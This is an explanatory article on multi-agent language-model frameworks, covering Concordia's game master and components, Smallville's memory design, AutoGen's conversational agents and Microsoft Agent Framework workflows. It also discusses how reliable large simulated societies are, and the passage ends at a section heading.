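# Multi-agent language-model frameworks and simulated societies: Concordia, AutoGen and the evidence on how groups of agents behave

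## What multi-agent frameworks are and what they are for

A multi-agent framework is a software library that runs several agents together and passes messages among them. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step. Developers use these libraries to split a job between specialised agents, such as one that writes code and another that runs it. Social scientists use them to simulate small populations, such as a town that holds an election, and study how they behave. Both uses took shape in 2023 and rely on much the same software, but developers and social scientists judge success differently.

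### Agents, and the libraries that connect them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, such as a menu in response to a request for one. The prompt is the text that goes in, such as "suggest a birthday dinner for six, one of whom is allergic to nuts". The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at one time, and ten years of family emails would probably not fit. A tool is an outside function, such as a restaurant's booking page, that the surrounding program runs when the model's output calls for it. Memory is text stored outside the model. The surrounding program searches it and copies the relevant entries, such as last year's note about the allergy, into the next prompt.

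An agent is a language model wrapped in a program that calls it repeatedly and gives it memory, instructions and ways to act. A multi-agent framework is a library that defines several agents and controls how they exchange messages. A single agent could plan a whole dinner, but with a multi-agent framework, one agent might propose the menu while a second checks the cost and a third places the order.

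AutoGen, an open-source library from Microsoft, is a task framework, meaning it is built to complete work. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) introduce it in *AutoGen* with an example in which an assistant agent writes code to solve a problem and sends it to a second agent. The second agent runs the code, or asks a human for input, and returns the result as feedback. The exchange continues until it meets a stopping condition.

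Concordia, from Google DeepMind, is a framework for simulating people, groups or institutions. An agent states an intention in plain English, such as "Alex makes breakfast". A separate entity, the game master, then decides the outcome and tells the agents what they observe. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an economic simulation, where the game master tracks each agent's money and can block a payment that the agent cannot afford.

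The two libraries share several basic features. Agents in both communicate mainly through text and need some record of the past. AutoGen's agents carry the messages they have sent and received, while Concordia's agents draw on a searchable memory because a full life history would overflow the context window. Both libraries also need a rule for when each agent acts. In an AutoGen group chat, a manager picks the next speaker. Concordia can run agents in sequence, as in a conversation; simultaneously, as when traders all submit orders at once; or with no common clock, as on social media.

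Task frameworks and social simulators differ more in purpose than in code. Developers can use Concordia to test a calendar app on simulated users, and Wu and colleagues count entertainment among AutoGen's applications. The purpose determines what can expose a bad result. If two agents write a faulty program, it may crash or give an answer that somebody can check, but a simulation in which two hundred agents hold an implausible election can run without errors.

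### Simulated societies before language models

Researchers simulated societies long before language models existed. An agent-based model is a simulation in which group outcomes arise from many individuals following their own rules. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation is a classic example, and it is simple enough to run with coins on a sheet of paper.

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) scattered 138 counters of two colours at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving the other squares empty. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the eight squares around it. If fewer than half of them share its colour, it moves to the nearest empty square where at least half do. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the counter leaves and the one it joins, so counters that previously met the rule may now have to move. The process continues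 until no counter has to move.

At the start, 43 counters fell short of the rule, which required only that at least half of a counter's neighbours share its colour. Counters of one colour had on average 53 per cent like neighbours, and counters of the other had 46 per cent. By the end of one run, these shares had risen to about five-sixths and four-fifths, and the proportion of counters with no neighbour of the opposite colour had risen from about 10 per cent to about 40. When Schelling lowered the requirement to roughly one-third, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to one, compared with more than four to one when it was one-half. An observer who inferred the preferences from the final board alone would get them badly wrong.

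The model is appealing because anyone can inspect the rule, change it and run it again, but it omits a lot. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and differences in income, and he doubted that his checkerboard quantities had any counterpart in the living world. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an annotated reading list, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Those judgements are compatible, because the model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce a segregated pattern without showing what produced the pattern in any actual city.

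### What a language model changes

A language model can make an agent's decisions without the researcher writing a rule for them. The researcher describes each agent's role, personality and history in ordinary language, and the model's output determines what the agent does. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) illustrates the difference with simulated pedestrians. Older agents followed a fixed cost function such as the shortest path, whereas an agent with a language model may go through the park because the weather is nice, even if the researcher never planned for that choice. However, researchers can no longer find the decision rule in the code, and it may change with the model or the wording of the prompt.

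In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) ran Schelling's model on a 20 by 20 grid and used a language model only to count one agent's neighbours by group. The agent received a sentence from each neighbour, "Sky is beautiful" from the blue group or "Fire is beautiful" from the red. For each sentence, the language model had to call one of two tools, which added to a count of similar or different neighbours. Ordinary code then decided whether the agent moved.

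In preliminary checks, the smallest of four models consistently picked the wrong tool for one of the simple messages. The next smallest got stuck when it had to classify three neighbours, and the two larger models passed every check. With one of the larger models, the share of contented agents followed the same path as under the hand-written rule. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the original.

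The cost figure is the more informative of the two results. A grid of that size holds about 320 agents, so one agent's own state shifts the contented share by about 0.3 percentage points. The experiment allowed confidence intervals up to 10 points wide, so it could hardly have detected a difference. The experiment does show that a model can fail at a task as simple as sorting neighbours into two groups, and researchers should test for this before using the model in a simulation.

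*SocioVerse2* (2026) lets a language model decide where simulated households move on real census geography, with no hand-coded preference for neighbours of any group. It measures segregation with the dissimilarity index, which is 0 when every neighbourhood has the same mix as the whole area and 1 when two groups live entirely apart. The simulated Black–White index was 0.78, which the paper reports as in line with the empirical level. A threshold rule with separate settings for each group gave 0.875, and a rule that chose homes by a utility score gave 0.839. Both rules overestimated Black–White segregation, and they also overestimated Asian–White segregation.

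This fits better than the hand-written rules did, but the reason is unclear. Language models learn from text, and a great deal of text describes segregation in American cities. The simulation may have captured how households respond to their circumstances, or it may have reproduced a pattern from the training text. Schelling's model does not have this problem, because its counters carried no information about American cities. The households' stated reasons do not settle the question, because the same language model generated them. One White family's rationale, for example, cited "demographic familiarity" and a safety score of 9.6 out of 10.

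### Three purposes, and why one run rarely serves them all

In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) sort people's reasons for building these artificial groups into three, with names adapted from a theory of tabletop role-playing games. An "Evaluationist" wants to find out which AI system performs better, a "Dramatist" wants a good story, and a "Simulationist" wants a faithful model of a real social process. Some users want synthetic data for training other models, but Vezhnevets and colleagues treat this as a background aim because the data must still suit one of the three purposes.

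One of Concordia's first examples, a small-town election in which one agent runs a smear campaign against a candidate for mayor, shows how testing models fairly can conflict with simulating society realistically. A researcher comparing two language models as candidates would need to give both the same starting position and opponents, judge them by an agreed score, and would also want to try them with unfamiliar partners. In a real election, one candidate is usually richer or better known, and a simulation that equalised them would remove some of what decides the result.

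A writer would set up the same town differently. The game master could tell the smear campaigner the plot in advance and hold back the crucial revelation until the night before the vote. That may make a gripping story, but a political scientist couldn't learn from it whether smears change votes, because the game master arranged for this one to matter. A political scientist would instead base the voters on survey data and let the rumour spread naturally. Most voters might well never hear it, which would be a failure for the writer but might be the result the political scientist reports.

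Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that one library can serve all three purposes, but a single scenario cannot serve them equally well, so the designer has to pick a main goal. A lively, believable transcript is therefore evidence only of successful storytelling. Believability is also the easiest of the three qualities to notice, so readers have reason to be somewhat suspicious when a paper uses it to support a claim about real people.

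### From Smallville to late 2026

Four projects from 2023 set the pattern for later work. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town of generative agents, which play characters and use their memories of past events to decide what to do next. Guohao Li and colleagues released CAMEL, in which agents take on roles and work through a task by talking to each other. AutoGen followed in August and Concordia in December. Concordia adopted its approach to memory from Smallville.

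Microsoft has since replaced AutoGen with Microsoft Agent Framework. It released a redesigned AutoGen, version 0.4, in January 2025 and moved the library into maintenance mode that October. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, this means continued bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features. In February 2026 Microsoft put out a release candidate of Agent Framework, which it named as the successor to both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another of its agent libraries (Microsoft, 2026). Version 1.0 followed in early April, and by late July Microsoft (2026) was publishing instructions for assembling teams of coding agents with it. Studies of AutoGen therefore describe a design whose ideas are still in use, although Microsoft now directs new projects to Agent Framework.

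Concordia reached a second version by 2025, and social simulators in general have grown much larger. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 simulations with a total of 25 million agents, and cites another system that passed one billion by replacing some of the full language models with imitations that need less computing power. According to the paper, the people in most systems are invented by a prompt, the surroundings are generic and the social ties are random, and the results are closer to "toy societies" than to models of real ones. Adding more agents of this kind does not solve the problem. The paper proposes drawing the people, surroundings and ties from surveys, censuses, maps and observed networks.

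### Coordination, shared errors and validity

How far anyone should rely on such systems depends on three questions. The first is whether the agents can coordinate, so that a group achieves something its members could not achieve separately. The second is whether the agents make the same mistakes on the same cases. Agents that run on the same language model may do so, and then a second opinion adds little. The third is whether we can learn anything about a real society from a simulated one. This is a question of validity, or how well a simulation's results support conclusions about what it is meant to represent.

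Each of these questions can be answered only by some methods. A controlled experiment can show whether a team does better than a single agent with the same resources. Records of failed runs can show where coordination broke down, but not how often teams succeed. For shared errors, theory can predict how much accuracy a group loses for a given overlap in its members' mistakes, but the overlap has to be measured by giving many agents the same cases. Repeating a simulation mostly repeats its flaws, so testing its validity requires comparing the results with data about people. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) borrow a ranking of evidence from medicine that puts effects in real life first, followed by laboratory experiments, observational data and, last, agreement with earlier theory. They also vary the required standard with the use, asking for less evidence when a simulation helps researchers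 choose their next pilot study than when it guides public policy.

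## How Concordia and its predecessors build a simulated society

Concordia's approach to memory comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a town called Smallville with 25 characters. The town had a café, a college, a park and some shops. Its characters ran on a model that also powered ChatGPT at the time.

### Memory, reflection and planning in Smallville

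Each character started as a one-paragraph description. John Lin's covered his job at the pharmacy, his wife and son, and what he thought of the neighbours. The program split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as a memory in a list called the memory stream. It then added everything the character did or noticed to this list as a dated English sentence, such as "The refrigerator is empty".

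Before a character acts, the program scores every entry in the stream and copies the highest-scoring ones into the prompt until the context window is full. The score is a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

The recency score falls by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the entry. The language model rates each entry's importance from 1 to 10 when the entry is created. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. For relevance, the program converts the entry and the present situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how closely the two lists align. In a conversation about a chemistry test, entries about the teacher therefore score higher than entries about breakfast. The program rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest entry gets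 0 and the highest gets 1, then adds them with equal weights.

Rescaling greatly increases the effect of recency on the ranking. An entry that has not been retrieved for two days keeps 79 per cent of its original recency score. Without rescaling, that drop would hardly change the ranking, but rescaling stretches the gap between the oldest and newest entries to the full range. The recency clock also restarts at every retrieval, so a memory that has been retrieved once is more likely to be retrieved again.

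Agents that relied on observations alone answered some questions poorly. When a user asked the agent Klaus Mueller which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gives the model the latest 100 entries and prompts it for three questions they could answer. The program then retrieves memories relevant to each question, prompts the model for insights, and stores these in the stream with pointers to the supporting entries. Later reflections can build on earlier ones. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

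Without planning, Klaus ate lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch was a sensible choice each time the program prompted the model for his next action. To prevent this, the model drafts the day in five to eight blocks, then breaks these into hours and finally into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. The program also stores the plan in the memory stream. At each step, the program gives the model what the character has just noticed and prompts it to decide whether to react. If the character should react, the program rewrites the plan from that moment on.

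### What the believability test could establish

Park and colleagues tested the design by interviewing the agents. They recruited 100 people, who each watched a replay of one agent's life and then ranked five answers to the same question by believability. Four answers came from versions of the agent: the complete one, one without reflection, one without reflection or planning, and one with no access to the memory stream. The fifth came from a crowdworker who had watched the replay and answered in character.

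The complete agent came first, with a rating of 29.9 on a system similar to the one used for chess players. Removing reflection lowered the rating to 26.9, and removing planning as well lowered it to 25.6. The agent without memories got 21.2, and the crowdworkers got 23.0, which was not a significant difference. The complete agent had collected all the memories used in the test, so the test could not show how a town of simpler agents would have developed. Park and colleagues expected the true differences to be larger.

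Evaluators found the crowdworkers less believable than three of the four programs, even though the crowdworkers were actual people. This may reflect the crowdworkers' haste more than the agents' quality, and Park and colleagues meant them only as a check of basic competence. Still, a ranking that puts people near the bottom can't measure how closely an agent resembles a person. Evaluators also couldn't have checked whether John Lin's answers were true of an actual pharmacist, because none of the 25 characters corresponded to a real person.

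The second test was a single run of the whole town over two days of game time. At the start, only Sam Moore's agent knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella Rodriguez's knew of the planned Valentine's Day party. By the end, eight agents knew of the candidacy and 13 knew of the party, and the researchers traced each agent's knowledge to a conversation in its memory. Five of the 12 invited guests came. Of the other seven, three cited conflicting commitments, and four had expressed interest but had not planned to come.

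Nobody scripted the invitations, so the agents did coordinate, though only modestly. They were also too agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading unrelated to her interests, and she later said she was interested in English literature. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In a study of how ideas spread, agents like these would probably make persuasion look easier than it is.

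Agents also made errors about the town itself. Some walked in on others in a one-person dormitory bathroom, treating it as shared because most dormitory bathrooms are, and some entered shops that had closed at five. Smallville's code set some of the town's physical rules, and the language model's output determined the rest. When an agent made an espresso, for example, the program prompted the model for what happened to the coffee machine. In Concordia, the game master determines the effects of agents' actions.

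### Concordia's agents

Vezhnevets and colleagues kept Smallville's memory in the first version of Concordia, but they let the designer decide how an agent gets from memory to action. The designer builds an agent from components, each of which maintains a short text about one matter, such as "Alice is at work". A component can use the language model to summarise memories, or it can run ordinary code. A hunger component, for instance, might track how many calories an agent has eaten and when.

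In the 2023 paper, an agent is a process with two sampling steps. Write *m* for the agent's long-term memory, *z* for the current texts of all its components, and *p* for the language model, which draws one output from the many it could produce. The agent first produces an action *a*, and then each component *i* produces its next text:

$$a_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid f^a(z_t))$$

$$z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid f^i(z_t, m_t))$$

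The functions *f* turn their inputs into a prompt, in the simplest case by joining the texts together. The memory *m* appears only in the second line, so the model does not receive the memory directly when it chooses an action, and a fact that no component has included cannot affect the choice. If Alice owes her brother money but none of her components mentions debts, she will shop as if she owed nothing.

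One way to choose components comes from James March and Johan Olsen, who studied how people behave in organisations. In their account, people act as though they had asked themselves what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what a person like that does in a situation like this. One of Concordia's early examples uses only these three questions as its components. Its four agents are friends snowed in at a pub, two of whom are in a dispute over a crashed car.

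An agent of this kind does what the language model predicts a person like its character would do, whereas agents in most economic models compare the consequences of different actions and choose the best. This approach suits habits, manners and social roles, which are hard to express as pay-offs. But it also makes the agent's behaviour depend on how the model represents such a person, and Vezhnevets and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a stereotype. The library can generate a backstory and childhood memories from a character's age, gender and traits, but in 2023 they had not yet checked whether the resulting agents showed those traits.

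### The game master and its grounded variables

When an agent attempts something, the game master works out the state of the world, what event results, who notices it and what else it changes. It stores the result in its own memory as an event statement, such as "Alice went to the grocery store and met Bob in the cereal aisle". Then it updates its components and sends observations to the agents who would have seen the event.

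A grounded variable is a quantity that a component tracks in code because it is too important to leave to text alone, such as an agent's money, the votes in an election or the fish left in a lake. The component also puts the current value into words so that the language model can use it when writing the next event. The code can be as complex as the designer likes, and may include differential equations or an existing financial model.

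A game master can also temporarily hand control to another game master. In a simulated fishing village, the main clock might advance an hour at a time, which works for gossip but is too coarse to simulate fishing. When an agent goes out to fish, a component can start a second game with shorter time steps, simulate the trip in detail and return the memories to the main game. Concordia simulates phones in a similar way, with apps that are real code.

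### What changed in version 2

The second version of Concordia made the game master an entity like any other, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025). An entity is a name with a set of components attached. It can be a person, with components such as memories and goals, a company with account books, or a court with proceedings.

In the design Vezhnevets and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper, an entity interacts with the rest of the simulation through only two calls, `observe` and `act`. `observe` delivers new information, which every component can process in two stages, `preobserve` and `postobserve`. The simulation calls `act` to get an action. This first runs `preact` on the context components, which might supply the agent's goals, its relevant memories and its view of the situation. The acting component combines these texts and returns one action. `postact` then lets the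 components register what the entity chose.

An entity can have many context components but only one acting component, because it takes one action per step. This limit is less restrictive because a step can represent a second or a year. Having a single acting component also makes it easier to compare two ways of making decisions, since a researcher can replace that component and leave the character's memories, goals and beliefs unchanged.

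In the first version, the game master also advanced the clock and ran the main loop. Version 2 makes clocks optional and moves the loop into a separate engine, with different engines for running agents in sequence, simultaneously or with no common clock. The choice of engine can affect the result. If two customers want the last loaf in a shop, taking turns favours whoever goes first, but if they act simultaneously, the game master has to settle the conflict.

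Prefabs are ready-made sets of components that a designer can copy and adjust. United Nations University lists several in the documentation for its Concordia Simulation Builder, a web application for setting up simulations without writing code. The basic agent prefab uses the three questions from March and Olsen, another adds planning, and a third creates a "rational" agent that tries to maximise its pay-off. Switching the same character from the basic prefab to the rational one can change the result considerably, so a study should report which prefab it used.

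### A purchase that the buyer cannot afford

One of Concordia's first examples has agents trade magic beans for money, with a component that keeps an inventory. Suppose Alice has 3 coins and Bob sells beans for 5 coins a bag. The table follows the order of calls in the library's first version. The names, amounts and sentences are illustrative, as is the check in the fourth row, which the designer would have to write.

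| Call | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| `update` | The inventory component refreshes its record: Alice has 3 coins and Bob has 4 bags of beans. |
| `partial_state` | The component returns the part that Alice may know, "Alice has 3 coins". The game master sends it to her as an observation, and it enters her memory. |
| `act` | Alice's components supply their texts, and the model returns "Alice buys a bag of beans from Bob for 5 coins". |
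| `update_before_event` | The inventory component receives the attempt, compares 5 with 3 and marks the payment as impossible. |
| `state` | The game master's components describe the world in words, including Alice's purse and the impossible payment. |
| Event statement | The model writes "Alice asks for a bag of beans, but she is 2 coins short and Bob keeps it". The game master adds this to its memory. |
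| `update_after_event` | The inventory component reads the statement and leaves the balances as they are. A component may send Alice and Bob an observation of the refusal. |
| `terminate_episode` | Each component reports whether the simulation should end. None of them ends it, so the next agent takes a turn. |

Alice may try to buy the beans when she can't afford them, even though her memory contains her correct balance, because her components may not retrieve it and the model may ignore it if they do. Once she observes that the purchase was refused, she may haggle or look for work on her next turn.

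The timing of the check matters because if the component compared the two numbers only in `update_after_event`, the game master might already have stored a statement that Alice had bought the beans. The code would not deduct the coins, but the game master's memory would still contain the sale, and later events could build on either version.

In version 2, the engine would deliver Alice's balance through `observe` and request her move through `act`. Her context components would respond to `preact`, her acting component would return the attempted purchase, and `postact` would pass the attempt back to the components. The engine would then send the attempt to the game master, another entity with its own components, and deliver the result to Alice through a later `observe`. A component that recorded "Alice owns beans" during `postact` would do so too early, because the game master would not yet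 have ruled on the purchase.

Without a grounded variable for money, the program does not track Alice's balance. The game master's model works from whatever its memory search returns. If that includes a sentence about her 3 coins, the game master may refuse the sale. Otherwise it may well write that Alice paid and left with the beans, since most visits to a shop end that way. Bob's agent then observes that he has earned 5 coins, 2 of which never existed, and may spend them elsewhere. The program reports no error. A researcher using this market to study prices would be measuring the effects of money that the game master had accidentally created.

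### Where errors enter, and what it costs to keep them out

Even when the purse is grounded, it is a number and the event is an English sentence, so something has to work out from the sentence how many coins changed hands. Unless the designer restricts the wording, a language model usually does this, and it may misread "Alice promises to pay 5 coins tomorrow" as a payment.

Many of the things social scientists care about have no obvious number to ground. The game master's model determines whether an apology ends a quarrel or a rumour damages a candidate. If a simulated town forgives its mayor after an apology, the result may show only that the model associates apologies with forgiveness. The risk is greater when the same model also runs the agents, because an agent apologises when the model predicts that apologising will help, and the model then determines that it has helped. The university's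 builder lets users choose a different model for the game master, which should reduce this overlap, though two models trained on similar text may share the assumption.

Concordia makes such faults easier to find. A run can store the text of every component alongside the action that followed, and Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest asking whether the action was reasonable given those texts. The fault lies in Alice's components if they had credited her with 10 coins, and in the language model if they had given the correct figure and she still spent 5. The game master's rulings can be checked the same way.

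The more direct remedy is to write the rules in code. Vezhnevets and colleagues allow the game master to range from inventing freely to staying close to hard-coded limits, and suggest that a designer code only the mechanics critical to the research question. For a study of prices, that would mean coding the agents' money and the goods in stock, but probably not the conversations between buyers and sellers.

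One drawback of coded rules is that someone has to know them in advance. In game theory, the modeller has to specify how everyone's choices combine into pay-offs, and one argument for Concordia was that it avoids this. A designer who codes the pay-offs loses that advantage. Coded rules can also prevent sensible behaviour. Alice might offer to sweep Bob's shop in exchange for the beans, or ask him for credit. A sale routine can't handle either offer if its only outcomes are paid and refused, while a language model can handle both without preparation.

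Users also have to write code, which is difficult for a political scientist who doesn't program. United Nations University's introduction to the builder puts a simple scenario with four agents at around 350 lines of Python. The builder's documentation gives 1,100 to 1,300 lines for the library's standard examples, which have two to four agents, and up to 1,600 for those with custom game masters and pay-offs.

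The builder replaces this code with a form and offers 38 templates, including a labour strike, a shared fishery and a flood evacuation. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announced that anyone can now download and adapt the builder's source code. This should bring in many researchers who could not have used Concordia before.

Easier access also makes it easier to overlook what a setting does. According to United Nations University, the builder can have a language model read the log after a run and reconstruct the history of its "grounded variables". A balance inferred after the run could not have stopped Alice from overspending during it. The builder can also repeat a simulation and measure how consistent the agents' questionnaire answers are across runs. This helps detect noise, but the answers will also be consistent if the game master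 makes the same mistake every time.

### Larger populations

Running Smallville's 25 agents for two days of game time cost thousands of dollars. Even at 2,000 dollars, that is 80 dollars per agent, which would be 80 million dollars for a million agents. Models have become cheaper since 2023, but calling a large model for each small decision is still expensive when simulating a city.

A survey by He and colleagues covers several platforms built for larger populations. OASIS simulates social media with up to a million agents. AgentSociety places its agents in a more realistic city and economy. Light Society has simulated more than a billion agents. It uses distilled surrogates, which are smaller models trained to reproduce a larger model's output.

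A surrogate learns from a sample of the larger model's decisions, so it should do well in common situations but probably less well in unusual ones that the sample barely covers. It can also repeat the larger model's mistakes. Poor handling of unusual behaviour may not matter much in a study of commuting, but it could matter a great deal in a study of a bank run or a riot, where a few unusual people can set off everyone else.

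In *ABSClaw*, He and colleagues ran 13 simulations, the largest with 5 million agents. They used an add-on called Adaptive Prototype Simulation, which reduces the number of calls to a language model during the run. All 13 simulations passed the validity checks in the team's own benchmark, which test whether the program ran, followed the task's constraints and produced the required files. Only three of the 13 tasks had any grounding in real-world data, so the results are mainly evidence that the software can handle populations of up to 5 million agents.

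### Grounding the simulation in real data

ABSClaw sets the rules of the world in code before the simulation starts. A user describes a simulation in ordinary language, and a language model writes a program for it from 26 fixed operations, which include sending a message, transferring a resource and asking a model for a decision. In the case of Alice and Bob, a model could still decide that Alice wants the beans, but coded operations would change the balances and log each change. A reader could check whether the program includes a rule about insufficient funds. In Concordia, that rule may exist only as a judgement that the game master's model makes at the moment of sale.

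The fixed operations also made the results less dependent on the model that wrote the program. He and colleagues compared ABSClaw with a version that wrote unrestricted code for 193 tasks, using five models for each. ABSClaw produced a working simulation with a usable score in 96.5 per cent of cases, against 76.5 per cent for unrestricted code. The gap between the best and worst models was 26 points out of 200 with ABSClaw, compared with 67 for unrestricted code. Another language model awarded part of the score, but its marks agreed closely with two experts' marks on a sample of 59 runs.

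ABSClaw can also draw its people, places and social ties from real data, such as weather records and the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. He and colleagues tested each kind of data by comparing a simulation that used it properly with one that used a scrambled or averaged version.

The most informative test was the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026. The simulation placed 60 agents in each of 73 constituencies, with characters based on the local census. When the same characters were shuffled among constituencies for comparison, about 17 per cent of the simulated votes in an average constituency would have had to change party to match the real result. With the characters in their proper places, this fell to 9 per cent, and the simulation was more accurate in 68 of the 73 constituencies. The election took place after the training data of both language models ended,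 so neither could have memorised the outcome.

The other two tests gave smaller or less certain gains. During a storm in southern Finland, local road and weather data reduced the average error in traffic flow from 37 to 33 percentage points. The error in traffic speed fell from 18.2 to 16.6 kilometres per hour, but the uncertainty range included no improvement. For the spread of news about the Higgs boson, using the real network of interactions instead of a random one with the same number of links reduced the error by 28 per cent.

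These comparisons show that real data can improve a simulation. This was not guaranteed, because a model could have ignored the local details. The comparisons do not show that the simulation is the best use of the data. The language models had probably read about earlier Scottish elections, and a forecast that repeated each constituency's previous result might have done as well or better. A fair test would compare the simulation with that forecast on the same 73 constituencies.

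## How AutoGen and its successors coordinate agents on a task

AutoGen has no game master. When an agent writes a program, the computer runs it and returns the output or an error message, so the agents learn the result from the computer rather than from a language model. The designer still has to decide who receives each message, who replies and when the conversation ends. Microsoft has redesigned how its software handles this coordination twice since 2023, and the current version lets developers specify much more of it in code.

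### How an AutoGen agent replies

In the 2023 version, every participant is a conversable agent, which can send a message, receive one and generate a reply. Wu and colleagues made replying automatic, so when a message arrives, the agent calls the function `generate_reply` and returns the result to the sender unless a termination condition is met. Two such agents keep a conversation going without a separate program to direct them.

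An agent's reply can come from a language model, a person or a tool. AutoGen's assistant agent uses a language model. Another agent, the user proxy, stands in for the user. It typically passes on what a person types and runs the assistant's code only if the person types nothing.

In one of the paper's examples, the agents had to simplify a fraction of square roots. The assistant wrote a few lines of Python, and the user proxy ran them and returned the answer, 5√42/27, with a note that the run had succeeded. The assistant then replied "TERMINATE", which ended the conversation. If the code had failed, the user proxy would have returned the error message and the assistant would have tried again.

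Developers can make the user proxy ask for human input at every turn or never. Wu and colleagues recommend starting with human input at every turn, even for a system that will later run without it, because this helps the developer find unusual cases and improve the prompt. They tested human input on a geometry problem that none of the systems they compared could solve unaided. With up to three hints from a person, AutoGen solved it in all three attempts. The hints supplied most of the method, so the trial mainly shows that the assistant can follow a correction.

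The assistant's prompt includes an instruction to write "TERMINATE" to end the conversation, but models don't always follow instructions. In a pilot study with 12 tasks, the pair of assistant and user proxy failed to terminate properly on nine tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo and on three with GPT-4. Developers can also set a maximum number of automatic replies in Python. This limit always ends the conversation, but it may do so before the agents reach an answer.

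### Group chat

When a conversation has three or more agents, each reply needs to reach all of them, not just the agent being answered. AutoGen's group chat has a manager that repeatedly selects the next speaker, collects that agent's reply and broadcasts it to the others. A language model selects the speaker, so the order can differ from task to task.

The pilot study tested a group of four agents, consisting of an engineer, a critic, a code executor and a user proxy. One task was to calculate the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the month's lowest price and selling them at its highest. With GPT-4, the group completed 11 of the 12 tasks and the two-agent pair completed nine. The manager's prompt framed the choice of speaker as a role-playing game. When Wu and colleagues replaced it with a plain prompt that listed the roles, the history and the next task, the group completed only eight.

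The AutoGen paper also credits the role-play prompt with fewer calls to the language model, but its figures show slightly more, 4.5 per task against 4. Twelve hand-written tasks are too few to rank the designs. Still, the wording of one prompt appears to have made as much difference as the extra agents.

AutoGen lets agents send a message to some agents and not others. In a chess program built with it, two players send each other moves, and a board agent checks each move first. A language model translates the player's sentence into standard notation, and if the move is illegal, only that player sees the error message. Wu and colleagues also tried the game without the board agent and instructed both players to make sure that all moves were legal, but illegal moves disrupted the game. The board agent had also given the players information about the position, so removing it took away that information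 as well as the legality check.

An agent can also put one conversation on hold to start another. In a tutoring example, a student's assistant that cannot solve a problem calls a function named `ask_for_expert`, which opens a separate conversation between a human expert and the expert's own assistant. The student's assistant receives only the final message from that conversation.

### What version 0.4 changed

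The automatic reply suits two agents that take turns, but it is awkward when several jobs should run at once. Suppose one agent looks for flights and another for hotels. If the coordinating agent waits for each reply before it sends the next request, the hotel search can't begin until the flight search has finished.

Microsoft's January 2025 announcement, *AutoGen v0.4*, attributes the redesign to users' complaints that the architecture was restrictive, the programming interface was inefficient, and developers had too few ways to find faults or intervene during a run. In the new version, agents exchange asynchronous messages, so the sender can carry on without waiting for an answer. Microsoft describes the lowest layer as an actor framework. An actor is an independent program that keeps its own records and responds to messages as they arrive.

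The flight and hotel agents can now work at the same time, so the hotel agent may book Friday night before it receives the message that the only available flight lands on Saturday. Developers have to anticipate such cases, and the library gained tools for tracing messages to help them see what happened in what order.

A second layer, AgentChat, kept the assistant, user proxy and group chat from the old version so that its users could switch easily. Microsoft's later migration guide lists this division into layers among AutoGen's problems, because the lower layer was too complex for most users, the upper one was too limited for complicated behaviour, and connecting the two took extra work.

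### Microsoft Agent Framework

According to Microsoft, Agent Framework takes its simple way of defining agents from AutoGen and its features for large companies, such as stored sessions and monitoring, from Semantic Kernel. Microsoft released version 1.0 on 3 April 2026 and committed to long-term support (Microsoft, 2026). AutoGen is now managed by its community, according to the README of Wu and colleagues' project, so a company that still relies on it should find out who would repair a security flaw.

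The main addition is the workflow, a graph that a developer defines in code. Each node, called an executor, is an agent, an ordinary function or a smaller workflow. Each edge carries messages from one executor to another. In one of the guide's examples, the first executor sends requests that begin with "image:" to a captioning agent and all others to a writer, so the writer never receives the image requests. In AutoGen's experimental graph feature, the edges determined which agent acted next, but every message went to all the agents.

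Routing is typed, so the developer declares what kind of data each executor accepts, such as text or an image. According to Microsoft, the framework checks before a workflow runs that connected executors accept compatible types and that every executor is reachable from the start. The workflow then proceeds in rounds, in which all executors with a waiting message run and the next round starts when they have finished. This makes the order of events easier to predict than with independent actors, although one slow executor can hold up the rest.

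Type checks catch a picture sent to a program that expects text, but not bad content. In the migration guide's AutoGen example, a writer's draft goes to an editor if the reviewer's message contains the word "approve", so "I cannot approve this" would also send it there. The Agent Framework version starts the message with a label, "approve" or "revise". However, the reviewer in this small demonstration is a function that approves any draft containing the word "solar", so it can approve a terrible draft in a message of the correct type.

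A workflow can also pause for human approval and save a checkpoint, which stores the executors' records, any shared data, pending messages and the workflow's current position. An agent could draft a contract on Friday, and the workflow could resume when a manager approves it on Monday, even if the computer had restarted. In the guide's example, the person receives the draft without the earlier messages or sources. A manager could judge the wording from the draft alone, but to check a price, they would need the developer to include its source in the request.

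The guide presents checkpoints as missing from AutoGen's teams, but the announcement of version 0.4 had listed saving and restoring progress among its new features. The difference may be how much of the work the developer has to do.

### Four ways to organise agents

These designs, together with others from 2023, give a developer four broad ways to organise a team.

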